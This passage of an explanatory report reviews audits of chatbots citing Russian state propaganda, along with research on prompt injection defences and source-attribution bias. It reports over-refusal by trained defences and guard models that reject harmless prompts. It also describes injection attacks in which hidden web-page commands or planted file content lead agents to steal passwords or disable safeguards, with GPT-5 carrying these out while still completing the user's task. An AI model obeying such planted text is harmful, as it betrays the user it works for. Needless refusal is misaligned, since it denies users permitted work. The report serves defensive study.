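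Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a smaller series of audits from September 2026, found an effect in the same direction. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. Policy Genome warns that a saved search result does not prove that the model read or used the page.

The effect has also appeared with a question in Mandarin. NewsGuard asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, and DeepSeek cited Sputnik's Mandarin site for the false claim that over a third of the population had signed it.

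An answer can cite a poor source and still be correct, however. Answers to checkable factual questions in the Latvian study were mostly accurate. Claude, for example, cited Russia's Central Election Commission when it described Latvia's electoral system. The description could be right, but the Latvian authorities publish the same information and would have been a better source.

### Why the results differ so much

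The choice of questions is one reason. Miller and colleagues took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers' bodies into meat products. They collected 3,000 answers from five models in English, French and German. In 16.6% of the answers, the model endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the Foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

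The models included small or older models such as GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI replied that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini, which had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. The results may therefore apply more to cheap models inside other companies' products than to the assistants most people use.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported a more reassuring result for six popular chatbots. The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard on 15 recent false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search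 results did.

AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context. NPR asked its questions only in English, and the Latvian results suggest that English is easier than Russian. NewsGuard had also already written fact-checks of all 15 stories.

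The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study of four chatbots in five languages, found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources more often when the question was biased. In June 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language released a benchmark of 75 questions on 14 propaganda narratives, in three languages and with neutral, biased or manipulative wording. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, Claude models came first among 60 models and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

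Claude Opus 4.5 scored the answers on that benchmark, so it might have favoured answers in the style of its own model family. Disinformation experts at Propastop validated its scoring, which reduces that concern. Mistral's low ranking also matches the results on data voids.

In June and August 2026, testers from Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, directly asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that the three chatbots in its title complied. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. The results show whether chatbots enforce sanctions, but they provide little evidence about whether propaganda misleads people who have not asked for it, because a user who asks for RT's headlines already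 knows whose view they are getting.

What the researchers count also matters, as the table shows.

| Audit | Questions | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even to dispute it | 70–71% |
| Global Disinformation Index | The same | Presenting the claim as true | about 20% and 34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | A national election, in Russian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
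| NPR | Recent false stories, in English | Anything short of a full debunking | about 25% |
| Miller and colleagues | Extreme claims from one operation | Treating the source as legitimate, or endorsing it | 16.6% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Pravda network claims, in English | Supporting the false claim | 5% |

If Mistral's four kinds of answer about Volnoye were equally common, an audit that counted any repetition of the claim as a failure would find a failure rate of 75%, while one that counted only endorsement would find 25%. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it began with a direct, accurate reply, analysed the premise or sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The flagged answer would probably not count, since it opens with Russia's claim and never says whether it is true.

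NPR's rule is strict, but it reflects how people read. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, and only one of them produced links. Counting only links would have missed some of Claude's use of state media, so the researchers had to read the text of each answer to find out what it relied on.

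The auditors and the companies that dispute their results have interests as well. NewsGuard sells data that AI companies can use against false claims, a NATO centre has reason to take Russian influence seriously, and the AI companies have products to defend. These interests are a reason to prefer audits that publish their questions and scoring rules, though they don't make the figures wrong.

### What reasoning about motive would add

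In most of the Latvian cases, the source's sponsor was public, as with Russia's foreign ministry. Yet only 5.4% of answers that cited the most-used hostile state media identified them as such. The Reporters Without Borders tests found a similar gap, with chatbots sometimes summarising sanctioned outlets after retrieving pages that described the sanctions (Poukhli, 2026, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*).

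Naming the sponsor would help the user judge the source, but the assistant must also decide what to believe. In the Volnoye case, the Russian ministry is competent, since it should know where its troops are, but it gains from announcing victories. The assistant could therefore estimate how often the ministry would announce a victory that had not happened.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that Russia has taken the village. The ministry announces every real capture, and it also announces a capture in a quarter of the cases where there was none. After an announcement, the chance should rise to 50%:

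0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.50

Now suppose that independent monitors report 90% of real captures within a few weeks and never report false ones. If they have reported nothing about this village, the chance should fall to 9%:

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09

A model that assumed the ministry never made false announcements would instead reach 100% after the first step, and the monitors' silence could not lower that estimate. Mistral's fourth answer contains roughly this mistake. In this example, thinking about motive is useful mainly because it allows other evidence to change the estimate.

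The monitors' silence is informative only because they follow the front line closely. Nobody tracks rumours about laboratories in Armenia that carefully. If independent sources would report only 10% of such events, their silence would lower the chance that the claim is true from 50% to just 47%. In a real data void, a model should often answer that the only available source has a reason to make the claim and that nobody else has checked it.

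Some assistants already reason this way without being told to. In NPR's test, Gemini explained that the monastery story came from a Russian campaign "aimed at deflecting blame", which identifies both a sponsor and an aim. ChatGPT noted that the figures for the Taiwanese petition seemed to originate with Chinese state media. But the chatbots may have been repeating articles that had already made these points. Claude's answer about Volnoye is better evidence of independent source criticism, because Claude compared the reports itself and found no outside confirmation.

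Motive is harder to infer when the sponsor is hidden. The Foundation to Battle Injustice calls itself a human rights group, and a model would not learn otherwise from its articles. A media background check could find the sanctions against the group, which are public.

A source's motive should also affect some answers more than others. Russia has little to gain from misdescribing how Latvians elect their parliament, but a lot to gain from influencing what Russian speakers believe about their treatment in Latvia. As many as 80% of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against them used hostile-state sources. The Latvian government has an interest in that question too, so an assistant that considered only Russia's motives would give a one-sided account. A better approach could be to consult court rulings, surveys of Russian speakers and reports by international bodies, and to tell the user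 what each government wants people to believe.

### Blocking the sources

A simpler approach is to keep propaganda sites out of the search results. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, argues that blocking their domains can reduce the problem when false content reaches a model through search, but that there is no similar remedy once the content is in the training data.

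The Global Disinformation Index tested Claude with and without a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. But a similar number of answers agreed with the false or contested claim in both cases, 10 with the blocklist and 13 without it.

The sample was too small to show that blocking has no effect. The difference between 10 and 13 is about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 22 points either way, so a useful improvement or a real deterioration could have gone unnoticed.

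Blocking may help less than expected because sites outside the list may carry the same claim, especially if an operation copies its pages widely. Removing the state outlet could even make matters worse by leaving a copy that does not reveal where the claim came from. A model that sees the claim on TASS, the Russian state news agency, could at least recognise that the source has a stake in it.

A claim can also persist without any obvious source. In March 2026, fact-checkers exposed fake videos of foreign rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister. Months later, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised the prime minister. The chatbots confirmed it in 11 of 24 answers. Claude's Russian answer named the singer Serj Tankian,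 although the journalists could find no such criticism by him. Because the question was broad, some of these answers may have had nothing to do with the videos. A block list would not correct a model that supplied the example itself.

NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that leading chatbots repeated false narratives in 20% of answers, while a model using two NewsGuard data filters repeated none. NewsGuard sells such data, and it compared its own filtered model with other companies' chatbots. A fairer test would run the same model with and without the filters, on claims that NewsGuard had not already investigated.

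### Misleading and helpful health documents

In audits of live assistants, it is hard to tell whether an error came from a bad search or from a bad reading of good results. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* by choosing which documents the models received. They used medical questions from two research competitions in 2020 and 2021, with web pages that experts had labelled as helpful or harmful. They also added documents that language models had written to mislead, some by reversing the facts in a helpful page and others by introducing subtle errors or false evidence.

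The researchers gave models different combinations of these documents. They also worded each question in three ways: neutrally, in line with the medical evidence, or against it. For instance, a user might ask whether a remedy works or word the question as if it does.

Misleading documents made the models' answers considerably less accurate, but accuracy held up when the models also had helpful documents. This supports the data-void explanation, because a model with one good source can often answer accurately despite a bad one. It also suggests why blocking may not be enough, since a block list removes misleading pages but does not supply the accurate page the model needs. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has likewise found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

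The models resisted misinformation about Covid-19 better than other health misinformation. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them to be careful with that subject. If so, good results on well-known false claims may not carry over to claims about an obscure supplement or a newly invented battle.

The study does not show whether the models reasoned about motive. The misleading documents had no sponsor to discover, and a model could choose the helpful document just because it matched what the model had learned in training.

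### The missing experiment

These audits record what assistants cite and claim, and occasionally whether they mention a sponsor. None directly tests whether reasoning about intent improves an assistant's answers, for example by giving the same model the same documents with and without an instruction to work out who benefits from the claim.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when the user asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. He was describing his experience, not a measurement, and a second attempt might help even if the user didn't mention evidence or sources. Inoculation prompts improved the detection of pro-Kremlin articles, but nobody has tried them on live answers about a place like Volnoye.

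The Global Disinformation Index's questions would suit such an experiment. Researchers could save the pages that Claude and Mistral retrieved, then compare the answers produced by an ordinary prompt, a prompt to check the answer again, and a prompt to consider each source's aim. The test would also need true claims, such as real captures announced by the same ministry, as does training a model to resist persuasion.

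## Injected instructions: what knowing the author's purpose can and cannot do

The shop page in the supplement case contains a hidden command to recommend the shop's capsules. An assistant works for its user, within limits that its developer sets, and the shop is neither user nor developer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, says that web pages, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, and that a model must treat any instructions in them as information.

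The rule applies whatever the author's motive. The charity page in this table is invented, and the other three documents come from the supplement case.

| | Good motive | Bad motive |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a command | A patients' charity asks AI systems to email the reader's doctor about iron tests | The shop tells AI systems to recommend its capsules |
| Contains no command | The medical review | The paid blog ranking |

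The assistant should carry out neither command. The charity means well, but the user did not ask for the email and may not want the doctor to receive it. An instruction can therefore be worth refusing even when its author has no bad motive.

It is not sufficient either. The blogger's payment is a reason to discount the ranking, but the ranking contains no instruction to refuse. A user may also want to follow instructions from a self-interested author. Suppose someone asks an assistant to install a printer using the manufacturer's guide. The manufacturer may have written the guide partly to sell ink subscriptions, but the assistant should still follow its steps for connecting the printer.

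### Instructions the user wants followed

The printer guide has some authority because the user gave it some. In the same way, OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow the instruction files in a user's project when the user asks for a new feature. This authority covers only the user's task, so the assistant has to work out what each step is for. It can connect the printer to the wifi because that is part of the installation, but it should ask the user before signing up for ink deliveries, which benefit the manufacturer. No explanation from the author would justify a step that sends the user's saved passwords to a server.

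OpenAI gives its models four ways to respond to instructions of this kind:

- ignore those that clearly have nothing to do with the task
- follow those that the user clearly intends and that carry little risk
- ask about those that the user might intend but that could have serious side effects
- in other cases, make a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the answer

The model should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the user's current project is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust.

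But an attacker can give a harmful step a plausible purpose. In *INFUSE*, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for necessary parts of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack, so a user who looked only at the finished work would often have noticed nothing wrong.

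### Ranking instructions by source

Developers have mostly tried to solve this problem by training models to rank instructions by their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed this approach. It compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. As Willison (2024) noted in a blog post, models could still follow harmless instructions in a document. A model would consider whether the instruction fitted the goals of the people whose instructions ranked higher.

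OpenAI now uses four ranks, with system messages at the top, followed by developers, users and the output of tools such as web search. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, wrote the rule as an operation on sets. B is the set of responses that are still acceptable, and Cᵢ is the set that would satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Starting from the top, the model updates B at each rank:

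Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A lower-ranked instruction therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked one. If a user asks for a comparison of iron tablets in English, an instruction on a web page to answer in Spanish has no effect. But an instruction to end the answer with a link to the page's shop conflicts with nothing the user asked for, so the formula, read literally, would let it through. A higher-ranked instruction has to add the rule that instructions in web pages don't count.

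Models are weak in about the same place. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security firm HiddenLayer. On average, models obeyed the system message over a conflicting user 84.6% of the time, but resisted instructions planted in tool outputs only 69.6% of the time. They resisted 80.3% of the planted instructions that would have exposed private information, but only 49.8% of those that changed the form of the answer, for instance by switching its language or adding a line of text, which may be all a supplement seller wants.

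Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction, while Qwen 3 235B resisted 5.4% of them. A detailed warning in the system message raised the average resistance rate from 63.4% to 76.2% but barely changed Qwen's rate.

These attacks came from fixed templates, and real attackers can adapt. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini against another model that kept generating new attacks. GPT-5 Mini's score on OpenAI's fixed set of injection attacks rose from 44% to 100%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack it on other tasks and revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 11.7% of their assignments, down from 36.2% before the training. The rate fell to 7.1% when the model also checked its responses for violations. A perfect score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist attackers who adapt.

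Ranking also fails if the software gives a text the wrong rank. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that attackers can imitate the labels that mark privileged text, which models have learned to give more influence.

### Checking what the model means to do

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a defence called IntentGuard. It looks for instructions that the model is about to follow, because a planted instruction does no harm if the model ignores it.

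1. **The model lists the instructions it means to follow.** Software writes the opening words of the model's reasoning so that it begins with this list. Before the model answers, the software makes it revise the list in case it has changed its mind.
2. **Software traces each instruction to its source.** It slides a window across everything in the model's context and looks for passages that share most of their words with the listed instruction.
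3. **Software deals with instructions from untrusted text.** It either asks the user to confirm them or removes the passage and runs the model again.

Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard with two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B, on simulated office, banking and travel tasks and on a set of web tasks. In the hardest attacks, another language model repeatedly rewrote the planted instruction to get past the defence. These attacks succeeded 72% to 100% of the time without IntentGuard and 8.5% to 10.9% of the time with it. The defence raised no false alarms on ordinary tasks, and it lowered the models' performance on them in only one of four settings, from 84% to 81%.

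The "intent" in the paper's title is the model's, not the page author's. IntentGuard doesn't check why someone wrote a page, so it treats the charity's request and the shop's hidden line the same way, which is correct because neither has authority. Unlike a filter that searches for suspicious phrases, it can also avoid flagging a tutorial that quotes an attack, as long as the model doesn't plan to obey the quotation.

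The printer guide is harder for this defense, because the model would list the installation steps and the software would trace them to an untrusted document. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks require instructions from retrieved text, and argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark that text as trusted. The user would then have to notice any bad step in the guide.

The defence also depends on the model listing every instruction it follows, because the software can't trace the ones it leaves out. In one test under attack, Qwen3-32B carried out 30.2% of the instructions that the researchers tracked, but more than a third of those (10.9% of all tracked instructions) were missing from its list.

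### Defences that learn the look of an attack

Training can also teach a model to reject text for the wrong reasons. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that fine-tune models to resist injected instructions. The researchers gave versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with these methods two harmless exam questions in one prompt.

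On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while ordinary Llama 3 refused 4% of the second. Accuracy on the second questions fell from 62% to 5%. Mistral with SecAlign refused 89.6% of the second questions, up from 2.3%. Attacks tended to come late in the prompt in the training data, and the models had apparently learned to treat whatever came last as an attack. Some of this may be a side effect of the methods' purpose, since many injections look like an unexpected second task, but the questions contained nothing harmful.

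Words common in attacks, such as "override", also caused false alarms. Li and colleagues tested *guard models*, separate programs that screen text before the main model reads it. A ProtectAI model rejected 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of harmless prompts containing such words. A Lakera model rejected 9.1% and 58.5%. The paper describes similar jumps in the fine-tuned models, but its results show those models rejecting at most 16% of the prompts with such words.

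The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. When the researchers removed only the suspicious words from each prompt, ProtectAI's rejection rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, but Lakera's only from 58.5% to 47.7%. The words therefore explain much of ProtectAI's rejections and a smaller part of Lakera's. Software manuals often contain words like "override", so such a guard model could block setup guides that users want an assistant to follow.

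Developers can reduce this problem by training on harmless text that looks like an attack. Guo and colleagues included requests that another model had rewritten to seem forbidden. When they left these out, the trained model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%, and its helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%.

### How often attacks succeed

INFUSE, from October 2026, gives agents longer and more realistic tasks than most earlier tests. Nguyen and colleagues gave 19 models 40 tasks, such as fixing software or organising files, on isolated machines where the agents could run any command. They planted 56 kinds of attack in the files, web content and program output that the agents would come across. The goals of the attacks included stealing passwords, corrupting data and disabling safeguards.

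Across 26,220 runs without added defences, a language model acting as judge found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. Automatic checks of the machines found evidence of success in 15.4%. The 19.6% figure may be too low, because the judge missed some successful attacks that human reviewers caught. No model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time.

Newer or more capable models were not reliably safer. The judge rated 26.3% of attacks against GPT-5 as successful, compared with 12.6% against GPT-5.4, 8.4% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. The benchmark has no results for GPT-6 models.

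The researchers then tried five defences on five models, using tasks and attacks where agents had been especially vulnerable.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Instructions not to obey embedded commands | 14.3% |
| Labels marking where each text came from | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing the text before the model reads it | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

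Plain instructions worked best. They told the models not to obey injected commands, without asking them to work out anyone's motive, but they made one model, Gemma 3 12B, noticeably worse at its tasks. The two guard models did poorly, probably because their developers designed them to screen conversations rather than files or program output.

The software around a model also affects whether an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, so the comparison overstates the protection these agents add.

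Other recent evidence suggests that the problem remains unsolved. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 public competition in which attackers beat all 13 models, including some with defences already in use, and produced more than 8,000 successful attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection better in OpenAI's tests. In direct injection the attacker types the command into the conversation, so that gain may not carry over to commands in retrieved documents.

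### Attacks that contain no command

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that attackers don't need commands to manipulate an agent. Suppose an agent is looking for the cheapest flight. A dishonest seller could hide an order to ignore other sellers, but it could also promise a generous refund that it never intends to pay. The agent would then choose that seller because it was following the user's instructions.

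Defences against injected instructions would not help here, because there are none to detect. IntentGuard would find one instruction, to buy the cheapest ticket, and would correctly trace it to the user. Ranking would not help either, because nothing on the page conflicts with the user's request. The wording is also unlikely to reveal the lie. Schlichtkrull notes that even human experts do no better than chance at detecting deception from surface signs.

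Schlichtkrull concludes that agents need to check claims as human fact-checkers do, and proposes five steps:

1. Choose which claims are worth checking.
2. Search for independent evidence.
3. Investigate the sources, including the one that made the claim.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim.
5. Explain the decision to the user.

An author's purpose matters in the third step. A seller's interest in the sale is a good reason to look for customers who received the refund.

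To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 misleading documents with the help of Claude Opus 4. They covered finance, health, law, politics, charities and useless products. For each document, 19 models had to decide whether to include it in a summary for a user. Some saw a sentence refuting the document, a background check criticising its source, or both. The last row of the table gives the average for all 19 models.

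| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| All models | 88.6% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

Every model did at least as well with the source warning as with the refutation, and on average the warning was far more effective. That is encouraging for teaching models to consider who wrote a document. But the agents received the refutations and warnings ready-made, so the experiment didn't test whether they could find that information themselves.

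All 60 documents were also misleading, so the test can't show whether a model would wrongly distrust a reliable one. A model that rejected every document with a warning attached would have scored a perfect 0%.

### What checking costs and where it fails

Suppose an agent reads 20 pages with ten claims each. If every check takes one search and two calls to a language model, checking all 200 claims takes 600 extra operations. Schlichtkrull's first step reduces this number by selecting claims that are doubtful or could do serious harm. If the agent checks only ten claims, such as those about the price, the refund and the seller's identity, it needs 30 operations.

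Accuracy is a bigger problem. Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated systems correctly judged 60–65% of real-world claims. Suppose 20 of the 200 claims are false, and a system is right 65% of the time on both true and false claims. It would reject 13 false claims and 63 true ones, so only about one in six rejections would be correct. Newer systems may do better, but an agent that discarded every claim its checker rejected could lose more good information than bad.

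Looking up existing fact-checks takes less effort and is often more reliable, because misleading claims tend to recur, but it doesn't work for a claim that nobody has examined yet. Schlichtkrull's charity scenarios are the clearest example. On average, models passed along 99.5% of the misleading charity documents, compared with 71.4% of the financial ones. Donations usually peak just after a disaster, when a fraudulent appeal may be only hours old and no reliable source has written about it. A search would also find nothing about a new, honest charity.

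Here the agent can do more by considering the consequences of a mistake. It can try to find out who runs the appeal and whether the photographs come from somewhere else, two checks that the US Federal Trade Commission recommends. If it finds nothing, it can suggest an established charity working on the same disaster, so that the user can still help and the agent doesn't have to decide whether the new appeal is a fraud.

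Attackers can also plant the evidence a fact-checker will find. The seller with the false refund, for example, could write a dozen posts while posing as satisfied customers. And fact-checking does little about the paid supplement ranking, which may contain no false statement.

### Why limits on permissions remain necessary

A model has to read a hostile page to analyse it, so an attacker can include text meant to influence the analysis. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a spam comment containing a statement to language models that it is not spam. A model that relies on that statement will misclassify the comment.

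Having a second model do the analysis helps only partly if that model reads the same text. Hiding the persuasive text, as the filter for agents with bad advisers does, removes more of its influence, but some model still has to read the page to extract its recommendation.

Small failure rates also add up. If an agent resists 99% of attacks and meets 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%:

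1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Developers therefore need limits that hold even when the model has been fooled. TechRepublic recommends giving agents only the tools and access that a task requires, and using ordinary software to check that the user is allowed to take each action. A person should approve payments, data exports, the use of passwords and anything destructive. An assistant that can only search and write might still recommend the shop's capsules, but it could not buy them or send the user's medical history to the shop.

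These limits do little against a misleading answer. Kang and colleagues point out that rules about an agent's actions can't stop an attack that only puts false information or a dangerous link into a summary. The rules also can't correct a bad decision within the permissions the user has granted. For example, if the user has asked the assistant to buy a good iron supplement, it is authorised to buy the blog's top brand.

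Asking the user to approve the purchase is useful only if the user has enough information to refuse. OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation train people to click yes automatically. Users would probably do the same with a request that gives only a brand and a price. The assistant could add that its main source was a blog that earns money from sales of the brand, and that it found no independent test of the product.

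## New biases, and how to test for them

A warning that a blog earns money from sales helps the user only if the assistant gives it about the right pages. A model that reasons about sources can also distrust an author because of their country, rate outlets by a skewed standard, or infer a motive that nobody had. Vigilance can also reject too much. The filter against bad advisers removed a lot of good advice, and some defences against injected instructions rejected harmless text.

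### The same words from a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns, health care and Taiwan. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement. The wording of each statement stayed the same, but the prompt either gave no source or attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model.

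Average agreement was usually above 90% when no author was named. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered it in all four models. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 percentage points for DeepSeek, which is Chinese, by 14 for Grok 2 and by 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant.

In one case, DeepSeek scored a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to follow Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of universal public health care fell from 95% to 0% when the statement was attributed to an American.

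Germani and Spitale think the models assume people share their government's view and mark down statements that depart from it. Marking them down is close to the opposite of vigilance about motives. A Chinese citizen who supports Taiwan's independence gains nothing from the Chinese government for saying so and may take a risk, so a reader has more reason than usual to think the author means it. Nationality is also much weaker evidence of an author's interests than an employer or sponsor is.

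The researchers picked out the two drops to 0% as illustrations. The effect disappeared on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with Chinese authors. Because the models rated opinions, the experiment does not show how much they would discount a factual report.

The effects are smaller and less regular in newer models. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of Popov's own texts on a scale from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen", and each model rated every combination of text and filename 152 times. The table shows how many points the name Chen added or removed compared with Sergey.

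| Model | Exam answer | Chess article | Teaching assignment | Book extract | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.07 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.22 | −0.28 | −0.21 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.24 | +0.01 | −0.11 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

An audit that reported only the averages would show almost no bias, even though the name lowered Gemini's mark for the book extract by a third of a point and raised its mark for the exam answer by a quarter of a point. These changes are small on a ten-point scale, but not compared with the differences between texts. Sonnet had the largest gap between two filenames for one text, 0.85 points, and its average marks for its best- and worst-rated texts were only 1.9 points apart.

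Popov then repeated the test on 90 machine-written texts. A steady preference for some labels over others accounted for about 18% of the variation due to labels for Sonnet, and about 63% for the other two models. The rest depended on the text.

A bias can also depend on how the text reaches the model. In a small check with one text, a filename that credited Claude raised Sonnet's mark from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov used an outside service. The filename made no difference when Claude's own software passed on the text, and it lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49 when the software opened an uploaded file. A bias test run through one interface may therefore be a poor predictor of bias in a product that uses another.

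### When the outlet outweighs the article

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them small, on 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. For each event, the models had to choose one of three articles. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles.

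Many of the models' choices depended on the outlets' names. The larger models mostly preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when the article under such a name came from a right-leaning one. Telling the models not to favour any source barely helped, and sometimes strengthened the preference. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reached the conclusion in its title by studying political bias in the sources that models cite.

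A model's preference for certain outlets' names is easy to exploit, because models recognise outlets partly by how their names are written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but in only 53% when it saw the account name @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues warn that a source could benefit from a real outlet's reputation by using a lookalike name.

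Models can also misidentify or omit the author, and then they can't reason fairly about that author's motives. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who had written various quotations, and found large differences in accuracy by the author's race and gender, even between equally famous authors. GPT-5.1 named Alice Walker as the author of a quotation when asked directly, but omitted her name when asked indirectly.

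### Origin is also evidence

One could reply that a model that ignored the source would be biased too. If one newspaper checks its stories and another doesn't, a claim deserves more belief when it appears in the first. Khan and colleagues accept that source preferences can help users find good information, and some of the preferences they found were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in 19% when they were about computer vision.

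So a change in the answer when the name changes is not proof of error. Its size has to fit what the name reveals, and it should shrink as other evidence comes in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that claims of a certain kind are true 95% of the time in one outlet and 80% of the time in another. A reader with nothing else to go on should believe them to those degrees. Now suppose the reader also finds an independent court record that is 50 times as likely to exist if the claim is true. In odds, the calculation is

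19 × 50 = 950 to 1, or 99.9%

4 × 50 = 200 to 1, or 99.5%

The outlet's name made a difference of 15 percentage points without the record and less than half a point with it. A model that still strongly preferred the first outlet after reading the record would be judging the claim by its origin alone.

This standard also distinguishes DeepSeek's reaction to Chinese authors from reasonable distrust of a ministry. A ministry making an announcement about its own army has an interest in the matter and a record that others can check, but the description "a person from China" identifies neither.

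### Skewed credibility ratings

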